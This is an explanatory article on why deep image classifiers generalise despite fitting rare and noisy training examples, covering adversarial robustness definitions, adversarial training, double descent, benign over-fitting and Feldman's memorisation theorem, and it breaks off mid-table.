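# Fitting rare patterns, generalisation and adversarial robustness in deep networks

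## What do the Bayes boundary, over-fitting and adversarial robustness mean?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It is often used for classification, which means assigning an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. To build a classifier, researchers collect examples with known labels (the training set) and adjust the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels. Deep networks can match almost every training label, including those of rare and odd examples, and still classify new inputs well, although statistics textbooks warned against fitting the training data so closely. The same networks also misclassify inputs that an attacker has altered by amounts too small for a person to notice. Training them to withstand such alterations usually makes them less accurate on unaltered inputs. Researchers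 disagree about whether the close fit is related to this vulnerability, and the disagreement is hard to follow without exact definitions.

### Clean error and the Bayes boundary

Statistical theory treats each input and its label as a random draw from a data distribution. The distribution fixes how often each input occurs and how often each label goes with it, and whoever trains the network does not know it. Write X for the random input, Y for its label and f for the classifier. The clean error is the probability of a wrong answer on an unmodified input:

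clean error(f) = P( f(X) ≠ Y )

Clean accuracy is one minus the clean error. Researchers estimate it as the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

Someone who knew the distribution could write down the best possible classifier without training, by choosing the most probable class at every input. This rule is the Bayes classifier, and the surface where the chosen class changes is the Bayes boundary. For two classes with continuous densities p₀ and p₁, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives the condition for a boundary point x as p₁(x) = p₀(x), which means that an input at x is equally likely to belong to either class.

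The Bayes classifier still makes mistakes wherever the classes overlap. If nine out of ten blurred photographs of a certain kind show a cat and the tenth shows a dog, "cat" is the best answer, and it is wrong one time in ten. The average rate of such mistakes over all inputs is the unavoidable error, which neither more data nor better training removes.

### Over-fitting, and what there is to fit

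A classifier over-fits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new inputs than a looser fit would. Classical theory explained why any sufficiently flexible classifier should over-fit, and deep networks are among the most flexible classifiers.

A close fit can capture both wrong labels and rare patterns, however. Wrong training labels are called label noise, and a network that interpolates (fits every training label, right or wrong) reproduces that noise. Other examples are atypical, meaning that they have the correct label but differ from most of their class. A class usually contains many subpopulations, or groups of similar inputs, such as one species of bird seen from one angle. Tail patterns are subpopulations so rare that the training set holds only one or a few examples of them. To test whether a network has memorised an atypical example, researchers compute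 a memorisation score, which is how much more likely a model is to label the example correctly when it was in the training set than when it was not.

### Adversarial examples

A tiny deliberate change to an image can make a good network misclassify it, whereas random noise has to be heavy to have the same effect. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would produce a wrong class of their choosing, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. This worked for every network and image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random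 noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable but left accuracy at 51%.

In the same experiments, a good share of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks the team had trained from scratch on a separate half of the data. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not just the result of over-fitting to one model or one selection of training examples. That seems right, since a quirk of one sample should not carry over to a network trained on another. But both halves came from the same source and could contain the same kinds of labelling mistakes and rare patterns, so the finding leaves open whether fitting these helps cause adversarial examples.

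Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how such a small change can have such a large effect. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input number by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is how many input numbers there are. No input number changes by more than ε, but the effect on the total grows with n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so shifting each one by 0.03 changes the total by about 92 times the average size of a weight. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them close to linear so that they are easier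 to train, and that the same attack, which takes little computation, therefore works on them.

### The perturbation budget and robust error

Unless a classifier gives every input the same answer, an attacker can change its answer by altering the input enough. A claim of robustness must therefore specify a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance.

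The most common measure is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any one colour value in the image. Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 the smallest step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to eight steps in either direction, or about 3% of the full range. A value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs.

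Euclidean distance is the usual alternative, and its values have a different meaning. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a Euclidean budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel, 25 steps in each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels.

The robust error is the chance that some change within the budget leads to a wrong answer:

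robust error(f) = P( f(x′) ≠ Y for some x′ within distance ε of X )

Robust accuracy is one minus this, or in practice the share of test inputs still labelled correctly after the attacker has made the worst change allowed. The definition keeps the original input's label, so it assumes that no allowed change alters what the picture really shows. Croce and colleagues say that researchers chose the usual budgets with this assumption in mind.

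An input counts towards the robust error either because the classifier already gets it wrong or because the classifier gets it right but has a boundary within reach of the attacker. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as an exact sum:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

where the boundary error is the probability of an input that the classifier labels correctly but that lies within ε of its decision boundary.

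Some works define robustness without using the true label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), for example, calls a classifier robust at a point if its prediction stays the same under every allowed change. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input meets this definition everywhere, which is why Chan (2020), in the university lecture *Robustness and Accuracy Trade Off*, describes such a rule as absolutely robust but useless. The same rule does not score perfectly on robust accuracy. With two equally common classes, its clean error and robust error are both 50%.

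Even so, a rule that gives every point the same label can have a lower error than the Bayes classifier when an attacker is present. Zhang and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of length ε and alternate the labels from strip to strip. The Bayes classifier labels every strip correctly, so its clean error is zero. But every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so the Bayes classifier's robust error is 100%, compared with 50% for the constant rule. This artificial example proves only that accuracy and robustness can conflict for some distributions, and real photographs may not resemble it.

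### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on unmodified examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label. Adversarial training uses examples that have undergone an attack instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal as a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations:

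min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, (x, y) for an example and its label, δ for the change to the example, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker holds the network fixed and looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for the parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. A later survey, *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), still presents the field in terms of this formula.

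In practice each round of training runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If the image has left the budget, bring it back to the nearest point inside.
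5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then update the network's parameters using the altered image and its original label.

Steps 1 to 4 are an attack called projected gradient descent. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step as large as the whole budget. It needs much less computation, but Mądry's group found that at large budgets a network trained on it resisted only that attack and had no resistance to the multi-step one.

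### Testing by attack and certified robustness

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run an attack and measure the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might fool the network on more inputs, so this share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

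The 2017 results on CIFAR-10 show how loose that bound can be. Mądry's adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with standard training. The adversarially trained network labelled 56.1% of the test images correctly under the one-step attack, but only 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty, even though the network itself had not changed. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to try to limit this problem. AutoAttack runs a fixed sequence of four attacks, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

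A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction stays the same everywhere within a given distance of an input. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which always determine whether a harmful change exists within that distance, from conservative methods, which either prove that none exists or give no result. In 2019 exact methods could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. Conservative methods scale better but may fail to certify inputs that are in fact safe. The share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

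Randomised smoothing, the method that Cohen's group analysed, is a conservative one. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times over, asks an ordinary classifier for its answer each time and returns the most frequent one. If the leading class has probability p_A under this noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, the smoothed answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

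R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. Sampling only estimates the probabilities, so in practice the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty. The best smoothed ImageNet classifier in the 2019 work had a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 67%.

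### A worked example: the rare cluster

An invented example illustrates these definitions. Each input is a single number, and the two classes, A and B, are equally likely. Class A follows a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. In class B, 98% of inputs follow a normal distribution with mean +2 and standard deviation 1, and the other 2% form a narrow cluster around −5 with standard deviation 0.1. This cluster is a tail pattern in a region where almost all other inputs belong to A.

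The simplest sensible rule is a single threshold at 0, labelling everything below it A and everything above it B. This rule mislabels the 2.3% of A that lies above 0, a similar share of B's main group and the whole cluster, giving a clean error of about 3.3%.

The Bayes classifier reduces the clean error to about 2.4% by also predicting B on a small island around −5. The cluster is so concentrated there that B is up to eighteen times as dense as A, and B is the more probable class from about −5.27 to −4.79. Predicting B on this island classifies 98% of the cluster correctly but misclassifies 0.2% of A. The main threshold also moves, but only to 0.005.

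If an attacker can move any input by up to 0.5, the robust error under the single threshold is about 7.6%. The island raises it to about 8.2%, because the attacker can push the 1.1% of A that lies between −5.77 and −4.29 into the island. The island doesn't reduce the robust error on the cluster, because every point of the island is within 0.25 of an edge and the attacker can push each member of the cluster out.

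| Rule | Clean error | Robust error, budget 0.1 | Robust error, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| Threshold plus the Bayes island (−5.27 to −4.79) | 2.4% | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| Threshold plus a wider island (−5.7 to −4.3) | 2.8% | 3.5% | 8.5% |

Widening the island does not help at the larger budget. To protect even a point at exactly −5 against a shift of 0.5, the island must run from −5.5 to −4.5. The attacker could then push every member of A between −6 and −4 into the island. That is 2.3% of A, already more than the 2% of B that the island is meant to classify correctly. This agrees with a theorem by Frank that, for smooth distributions on a line, there is always a best robust rule whose intervals are all longer than 2ε. With a budget of 0.5, that means longer than 1, but the Bayes island is only 0.49 wide.

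The Bayes boundary can be complicated. In this example it has three points where a simple rule has one, and a classifier with a small island around a rare group may be closer to the ideal than a smoother one. Following that boundary can also reduce robustness, depending on the attacker's budget. When the attacker can move inputs by only 0.1, the island lowers both the clean error and the robust error, but it stops lowering the robust error at a budget of about 0.21. The main threshold does not contribute to this conflict between clean and robust error, because its best position stays within 0.01 of 0 at every budget in the table.

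The calculation so far assumed that the distribution is known, but a learning algorithm has only a training set. The cluster makes up 1% of the data, so a training set of 100 examples will contain about one member of it, a single point near −5 with the label B. A mislabelled member of A at −5 would look exactly the same in the training data. Adding the island lowers the clean error by about 0.9 percentage points if the point is a true member of the cluster, but raises it by about 0.1 if the label is wrong and no cluster exists. At a budget of 0.5, the robust error rises by a little over half a percentage point in both cases.

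These numbers come from a one-dimensional distribution built to produce the conflict, whereas a photograph has thousands of dimensions. The example leaves open whether fitting the tail improves accuracy for real networks on real data, and whether it causes their fragility.

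## Why was a complex classifier expected to drift from the Bayes boundary, and did deep networks do so?

Statisticians traditionally advised against making a classifier fit odd training points, such as the single B near −5 in the rare-cluster example. They had two good reasons: a theorem about flexible classifiers, and an explanation of how noise affects a classifier that fits its training data closely.

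### The case for a simple boundary

Training error usually understates the error on new inputs, because the training procedure chose the classifier for its low training error. Classical theory limits the size of this gap. Take a single rule, fixed before anyone sees the data, and n training examples. The chance that its training error falls short of its clean error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). If the procedure can choose among M rules, the chance that at least one of them has such a gap is at most M times as large. Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds for every rule at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

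clean error ≤ training error + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The second term grows with the number of rules available. A classifier with 45 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2¹⁴⁴⁰ possible rules. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 1%, the term is about 10 percentage points. With 1.65 million parameters it is about 1,900 percentage points, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. For infinite families of rules, theorists replace ln M with other measures of complexity, such as the VC dimension (the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way) or Rademacher complexity (how well the family can fit random labels).

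The bias-variance account explains how the extra error arises. Imagine training the same kind of model on many different training sets. Bias is the distance between the average of these fits and the truth, and variance is how much the fits differ from one another. For squared error,

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

A more flexible model has less bias, but it also fits the noise in its training set, including the wrong labels. Textbooks therefore drew test error as a U-shaped curve, which falls as bias shrinks and then rises as variance dominates.

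For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier interpolates because it gives each new input the label of the closest training example. If two classes are well separated and 10% of the training labels are wrong at random, each mislabelled example is surrounded by a small region where the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier. Together these regions contain about 10% of new inputs. More data makes the regions smaller but more numerous, so this share stays the same. A majority vote among the 25 nearest examples no longer fits the wrong labels, and away from the true boundary it disagrees with the Bayes classifier on only about one in six million inputs.

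The remedy was regularisation, meaning any change to training that discourages complicated fits. Common forms are weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), early stopping and data augmentation (training on cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images). *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains the standard reasoning that fitting each mislabelled point or outlier requires additional complexity, so a trainer who balances complexity against training error can fit the patterns without fitting the noise.

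This reasoning still holds for many models. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compares a small deep network with a linear classifier that used pixel values and products of pairs of pixel values. The network had 269,722 parameters, the linear classifier had about as many, and both fitted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The linear classifier labelled only 49% of test images correctly, which is consistent with the conventional view, but the deep network labelled 92% correctly.

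### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether limits on what networks can fit might explain such results. The researchers trained standard networks twice with the same settings, once on the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

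| Network and data | Labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | Random crops, weight decay | 100% | 89.1% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | None | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | None | 100% | 9.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | Augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.2% | 77.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | None | 99.5% | 59.8% |
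| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | None | 95.2% | 0.1% |

The networks also fitted CIFAR-10 when the team replaced the images with random noise, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The paper proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 parameters, compared with 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

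These results show that a bound whose complexity term depends only on the network design can be true without explaining why the network did well on the true labels. The term is the same for true and random labels, so the bound must allow for the gap of 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy that occurred with random labels. It therefore cannot guarantee a smaller gap for the true labels, where it was only 14 points. This argument does not apply to bounds that also use properties of the trained network or the data, although Zhang, Bengio and colleagues judged that the norm-based bounds of the time did not explain their results either.

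Regularisation helped, but the networks also generalised without it. Removing all of it lowered test accuracy by about 3 percentage points for the small Inception network and 18 for the ImageNet network, which still reached 59.8%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Without regularisation, test accuracy on ImageNet had peaked at 63.2% earlier in training, so the last stage of fitting did some harm, which gives the older view some support. There was no such decline on CIFAR-10.

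A variant with partly random labels comes closer to measuring drift from the Bayes boundary. That boundary is unknown for photographs, but giving some of the images a random class doesn't move it, because the true class remains the most probable label for each image. The networks fitted every corrupted CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. Their test error rose steadily with the fraction of random labels, reaching 90% only when all the labels were random. Some of this rise comes from having fewer correct labels to learn from, but the networks do seem to drift gradually as they fit more noise, and they keep much of the real pattern.

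### Simple patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks fit real data by memorising examples, as they must with random labels. They trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single pass through the data. With real images, the network got many of the same examples right every time and others wrong every time, which suggests that it was learning patterns that some examples share. With random-noise inputs, how often the network got each example right varied about as much as it would by chance.

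They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the noise. They also searched around each held-out image for a change of at most 0.3 brightness steps, on a scale from 0 to 255, that altered the predicted class. The share of images with such a change rose greatly as the network fitted the noise, so the boundary was becoming more intricate, as expected on the conventional account.

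The order of learning is therefore part of the explanation. A network fits the broad pattern first and only later adds corrections for individual examples. But by the end it has still fitted nearly every example, and the order of learning doesn't explain why those late corrections do so little damage.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* also shows that deep networks can fit their training data and still generalise badly. It reports a deliberate search for such fits on photographs of house numbers, using an extra term in the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The resulting network labelled 100% of the training images correctly but only 28.2% of the test images, whereas the same design with ordinary training scored 100% and 97.1%. In a two-dimensional version of the experiment, the bad fit left training points on small islands or at the tips of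 narrow peninsulas, roughly as textbooks had predicted for complex classifiers.

Ordinary training seems to avoid these solutions because they occupy very little of the space of possible parameters. In the house-number experiment, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* estimates that the volume around the good solutions is at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the volume around the bad ones. Thirteen different optimisation methods, two of which used no gradients, all found solutions that generalised far better than the linear model, so the good generalisation is unlikely to depend entirely on one training algorithm. But the explanation is still informal, and volume in parameter space is hard to define because rescaling the parameters can change it without changing the classifier.

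### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that enlarging a model beyond a certain size usually improves it, whereas the U-shaped curve implies that enlarging a network that already fits its training set should make it worse. They called the pattern double descent because test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows. The peak lies at the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit all the training labels.

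Their clearest experiment used a model that adds up N random features of an image, each multiplied by an adjustable coefficient, and trained it on n = 10,000 handwritten digits. The curve arises as follows:

1. When N is far below n, the model cannot fit every example. Adding features first lowers test error and then begins to raise it, as in the textbook.
2. When N equals n, there is generally just one set of coefficients that fits everything. It has to rely on features that have little to do with the digits and give them very large coefficients, so the function swings wildly between training points. In the experiment this model was no better than guessing.
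3. When N exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest overall size (the minimum norm). As N grows there are more candidates, so the smallest one gets smaller and the function gets smoother. Test error fell below the lowest point of the original U.

Belkin and colleagues also fitted ten points on a line. The norm of the coefficients was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000. The larger model had a hundred times as many parameters, but it was simpler as measured by the norm, which was the measure that mattered. They found similar curves for two-layer networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees).

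However, a small norm is not a full explanation. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had earlier used a minimum-norm method to fit handwritten digits exactly, with a test error of 1.2%. Preparing the images differently halved the error but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. The comparison is loose because the data differed, but it does show that the norm alone does not predict accuracy.

Parameter counts are also an unreliable way to locate the threshold. Belkin's group estimated that a network might need about a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, and concluded that the U-shaped curve was the better guide for many ImageNet networks of the time. But the much smaller Inception V3 had already fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, roughly the largest number of examples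 that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Longer training raises this number, and the paper reports double descent over training time in networks of fixed size. More data can also hurt, because it raises the threshold and may leave a model that was well past it at the peak in test error.

*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that the peak grows with the share of wrong labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), double descent over training time did not appear at any network width when fewer than 2.5% of labels were wrong. The classical account therefore seems right that fitting noise is harmful when a model has no spare capacity, but it was wrong to assume that test error keeps rising for all larger models.

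### Benign over-fitting

Over-fitting is benign when a model fits noisy training data exactly and loses little or no clean accuracy. The nearest-neighbour classifier's over-fitting is not benign, because it predicts each wrong label over as large a region as a correct one. If the region around each wrong label were tiny, a classifier could fit all of them and still agree with the Bayes classifier almost everywhere. For example, 5,000 wrong labels, each affecting one new input in ten million, would add at most 0.05 percentage points to the average error on new inputs. An attacker who can search for these regions might still find them.

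A made-up regression example shows how a fit can produce such spikes. Each input has one strong feature, with variance 1, which determines the correct output, and p = 10,000 irrelevant weak features, each with variance 1/p. The outputs of the n = 100 training examples contain noise with variance σ². Minimum-norm regression picks the smallest weights that reproduce all 100 outputs exactly.

1. A modest weight on the strong feature improves the fit to all 100 examples at once, so the method gives that feature about 99% of its correct weight.
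2. What is left over at each example is mostly noise. With so many weak features, the weak parts of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The method can therefore fit one example's noise along that example's own direction and barely disturb the other 99.
3. The weak part of a new input is almost perpendicular to all of these directions too, with an overlap of about 1% (1/√p). It picks up about 1% of each example's noise, with random signs, and the 100 contributions together add only about 0.01σ² to the squared error.

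The fitted function follows the main trend and departs from it noticeably only near a training example, because there are many more weak features (p) than examples (n). If the features are Gaussian, the noise passed on through the weak features is roughly n/(p − n − 1) times σ². This is about 11σ² with 110 weak features, σ² with 200 and 0.01σ² with 10,000. The decline is a small-scale version of the second descent.

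*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) contains the general conditions for minimum-norm regression. Sort the directions in the data by their variances, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions share the variance that remains after the first k:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

For near-optimal predictions, r₀ must be small compared with n, so that the real pattern can be learned. Once k strong directions are set aside, with k also small compared with n, both r_k and R_k must be large compared with n, so that the noise can spread out. In the example, r₀ is 2, and both ranks are 10,000 after the one strong direction is set aside. Many kinds of data don't meet these conditions. If the variances fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, r_k is about k, so it doesn't reach n until about n directions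 have been set aside. The fit would then have about as many strong directions as examples, and the noise would spoil its predictions.

These conditions are specific to the Euclidean norm, the natural choice because gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution that minimises it. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to other norms. It shows that even for the sum of the absolute weights, a well-studied alternative, whether benign over-fitting occurs can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

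All of these theorems concern linear regression, and trained deep networks may not come close to meeting their conditions. The experiments with partly random labels suggest a less favourable outcome for networks, in which fitting the noise reduces accuracy somewhat but leaves predictions far better than chance. Theorists call this tempered over-fitting. On ordinary benchmarks with few wrong labels, the loss of accuracy may be too small to notice.

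### Why interpolate at all?

In the regression example, deleting the 10,000 weak features would make interpolation impossible but slightly improve predictions, because the noise could no longer affect them through those features. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, object that this whole line of work shows interpolation to be harmless under certain conditions but gives no reason to prefer it. The theorems show that an interpolating method can reach the best possible error under those conditions, but a suitably regularised method that does not interpolate reaches it too.

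The most accurate image classifiers of the time did interpolate, and this needs an explanation. Feldman notes that deep networks typically reached 95% to 100% accuracy on their training data even when their test accuracy was only 50% to 80%. One proposed reason is that gradient methods can converge faster when a single set of parameters fits every example. Feldman doubts this because interpolation does not seem to affect the training speed of neural networks much, and because nearest-neighbour methods and boosting tend to interpolate without using gradient descent. His explanation is that some of the examples that look like noise are rare but correctly labelled, and that a learner that doesn't fit them will misclassify new inputs of the same kind.

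## Must a learner memorise rare examples to classify the tail correctly?

Feldman turned this explanation into a theorem about how much each rare example that a learner leaves unfitted adds to its error. The theorem concerns long-tailed data, in which a few subpopulations are common and many rare ones together make up a large share of the inputs. As evidence that real images are distributed this way, he cites human annotations of SUN, a collection of photographs. A few kinds of object account for most of the examples there. Within a class, a few variations also account for most of the examples, such as the different ways a bus can be partly hidden. Subpopulations depend on the features a learner uses and need not match categories that a person would name, so nobody can simply count them.

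### The model and the theorem

In the simplest version of the model, each subpopulation is a single point, so all its members are identical. A learning problem with N points arises in three steps:

1. Draw a frequency for each point at random from a fixed list, independently of the other points, and rescale the frequencies so that they add up to 1.
2. Draw the true labels of the points, independently of the frequencies.
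3. Draw n training examples according to the frequencies and give them to the learner with their labels.

The learner may have the list of frequencies but not the record of which point received which one. Its error is the chance of mislabelling a new input, averaged over all possible problems, and opt is the lowest average error any learner can achieve. Opt differs from the error of the Bayes classifier, which is zero here because that classifier is defined using the true labels, while even the best learner has to guess the labels of points it has not seen.

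The theorem states that

error ≥ opt + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples left unfitted)

where a learner leaves an example unfitted if the trained model gives it a label other than its training label. The price per example is

τ₁ = E[ α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ] / E[ α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ]

Here α is the frequency of a random point and E is the average over the possible frequencies. A point with frequency α turns up exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of a point given that it turned up exactly once. A learner that mislabels such a point should expect to get a share τ₁ of new inputs wrong as a result.

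The proof relies on labels and frequencies being independent. The expected error is then a sum over all points of the chance that the learner mislabels the point times the point's expected frequency. That expected frequency is τ₁ for every point seen once, and a similar formula covers points seen twice or more. For unseen points, the best the learner can do is pick the most probable label. The sum is therefore smallest when the learner fits every training label, and each example it fails to fit adds that example's expected frequency to the error.

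### A worked example

Suppose the frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common subpopulation has frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, the most common subpopulation supplies about 4,400 examples, while the rarest has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing at all. Feldman calculates that about 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones from their subpopulation. He also calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n, or one new input in 106,000.

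A learner that mislabelled all 8,500 would add 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or about 8 percentage points, to its error. If there are ten equally common classes and the other examples give no clue to these labels, a learner that ignores the once-seen examples will still guess a tenth of the labels correctly, so its extra error is 0.9 × 8, or about 7 points.

The best learner's error can be calculated in the same way. About 17% of new inputs come from subpopulations that never appeared in training, and the best learner guesses wrong on nine tenths of those, for an error of about 15%. Ignoring the once-seen examples raises the error from about 15% to 22%. With two classes, where half the guesses are right, it rises from 8.5% to about 12.5%.

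The error added by ignoring once-seen examples depends on how much of the data comes from subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n, which supply about one training example each. If every frequency is either far above or far below 1/n, there may still be many once-seen examples, but nearly all of them come from subpopulations too rare to affect the error much. In one such case, where no rare subpopulation has a frequency above 1/(2n²), ignoring all once-seen examples adds at most 1/n to the error.

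### Why a learner must also fit outliers

Some examples seen only once come from subpopulations so rare that fitting them is useless, but a learner has to fit them anyway because it cannot tell them from the useful ones. Another of Feldman's examples, with n set to 10,000, illustrates this using two frequencies and two classes. Half of inputs come from 5,000 useful subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. The other half come from 50 million outlier subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million.

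On average, about 1,840 of the useful subpopulations and 5,000 of the outliers appear exactly once. A learner that could tell the two kinds apart could skip the outliers and lose at most 0.005 percentage points of accuracy. But a learner with only one example of each can't tell them apart. If it skips them all, it misclassifies half of the 1,840 useful subpopulations and loses about 9 percentage points. So it has to fit all 6,840, although about 73% of them will almost never matter again.

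Classical generalisation bounds are a poor guide to whether a learner should fit rare examples, because they use no information about how often each pattern occurs. Such a bound must hold even if every example seen once is an outlier, in which case fitting those examples adds complexity without improving accuracy. Feldman shows that a learner that used Rademacher complexity or a similar measure to decide how many labels to memorise would fit none of the examples seen once.

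The model does assume part of this conclusion, since a point in it carries no information about its own frequency. A photograph may carry some, as heavy blur, for example, might suggest an outlier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing frameworks for conflating valid but atypical examples with noise, and describes earlier attempts to separate them, such as checking whether several models agree on an example. If such clues work, the theory requires less fitting because a learner can safely skip some outliers, but the learner would still have to fit the rare examples that look valid.

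### When fitting requires memorising

A learner can fit an example without memorising it if the other examples already reveal the label. The memorisation score separates the two cases, and Feldman writes it as

mem(A, S, i) = P[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S ] − P[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i ]

Here A is the training procedure, S is the training set, h is the resulting model and (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the example. The probabilities are over the randomness in training. If 98 of 100 networks trained with a photograph label it correctly, but only 20 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.78. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

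In expectation, the average score over a training set is almost exactly the gap between training accuracy and clean accuracy. For the ImageNet network trained without regularisation, that gap was about 40 percentage points, so its average score must have been about 0.4.

By definition, the chance that a learner gets a training example wrong equals the chance that it would get the example wrong without having seen it, minus the example's memorisation score. A learner therefore needs to memorise only the labels it could not have inferred. The Zipf calculation assumes that it can infer none of the once-seen labels, because each subpopulation's label is random and independent of the rest. Real classes are more orderly, and a network that has seen thousands of birds may recognise an unusual one. If it could infer 80% of the once-seen labels, not memorising the others would lower accuracy by about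 1.4 points instead of 7. The share of once-seen labels that a network can infer is probably the largest uncertainty in applying the theory, and it can only be measured on real data.

Some training methods limit memorisation, including strong regularisation, model compression and differential privacy (a guarantee that no single training example changes the result much). Feldman calculates what it would cost to keep every score at or below 0.5, again with ten classes, Zipf frequencies and labels that the learner cannot infer:

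| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
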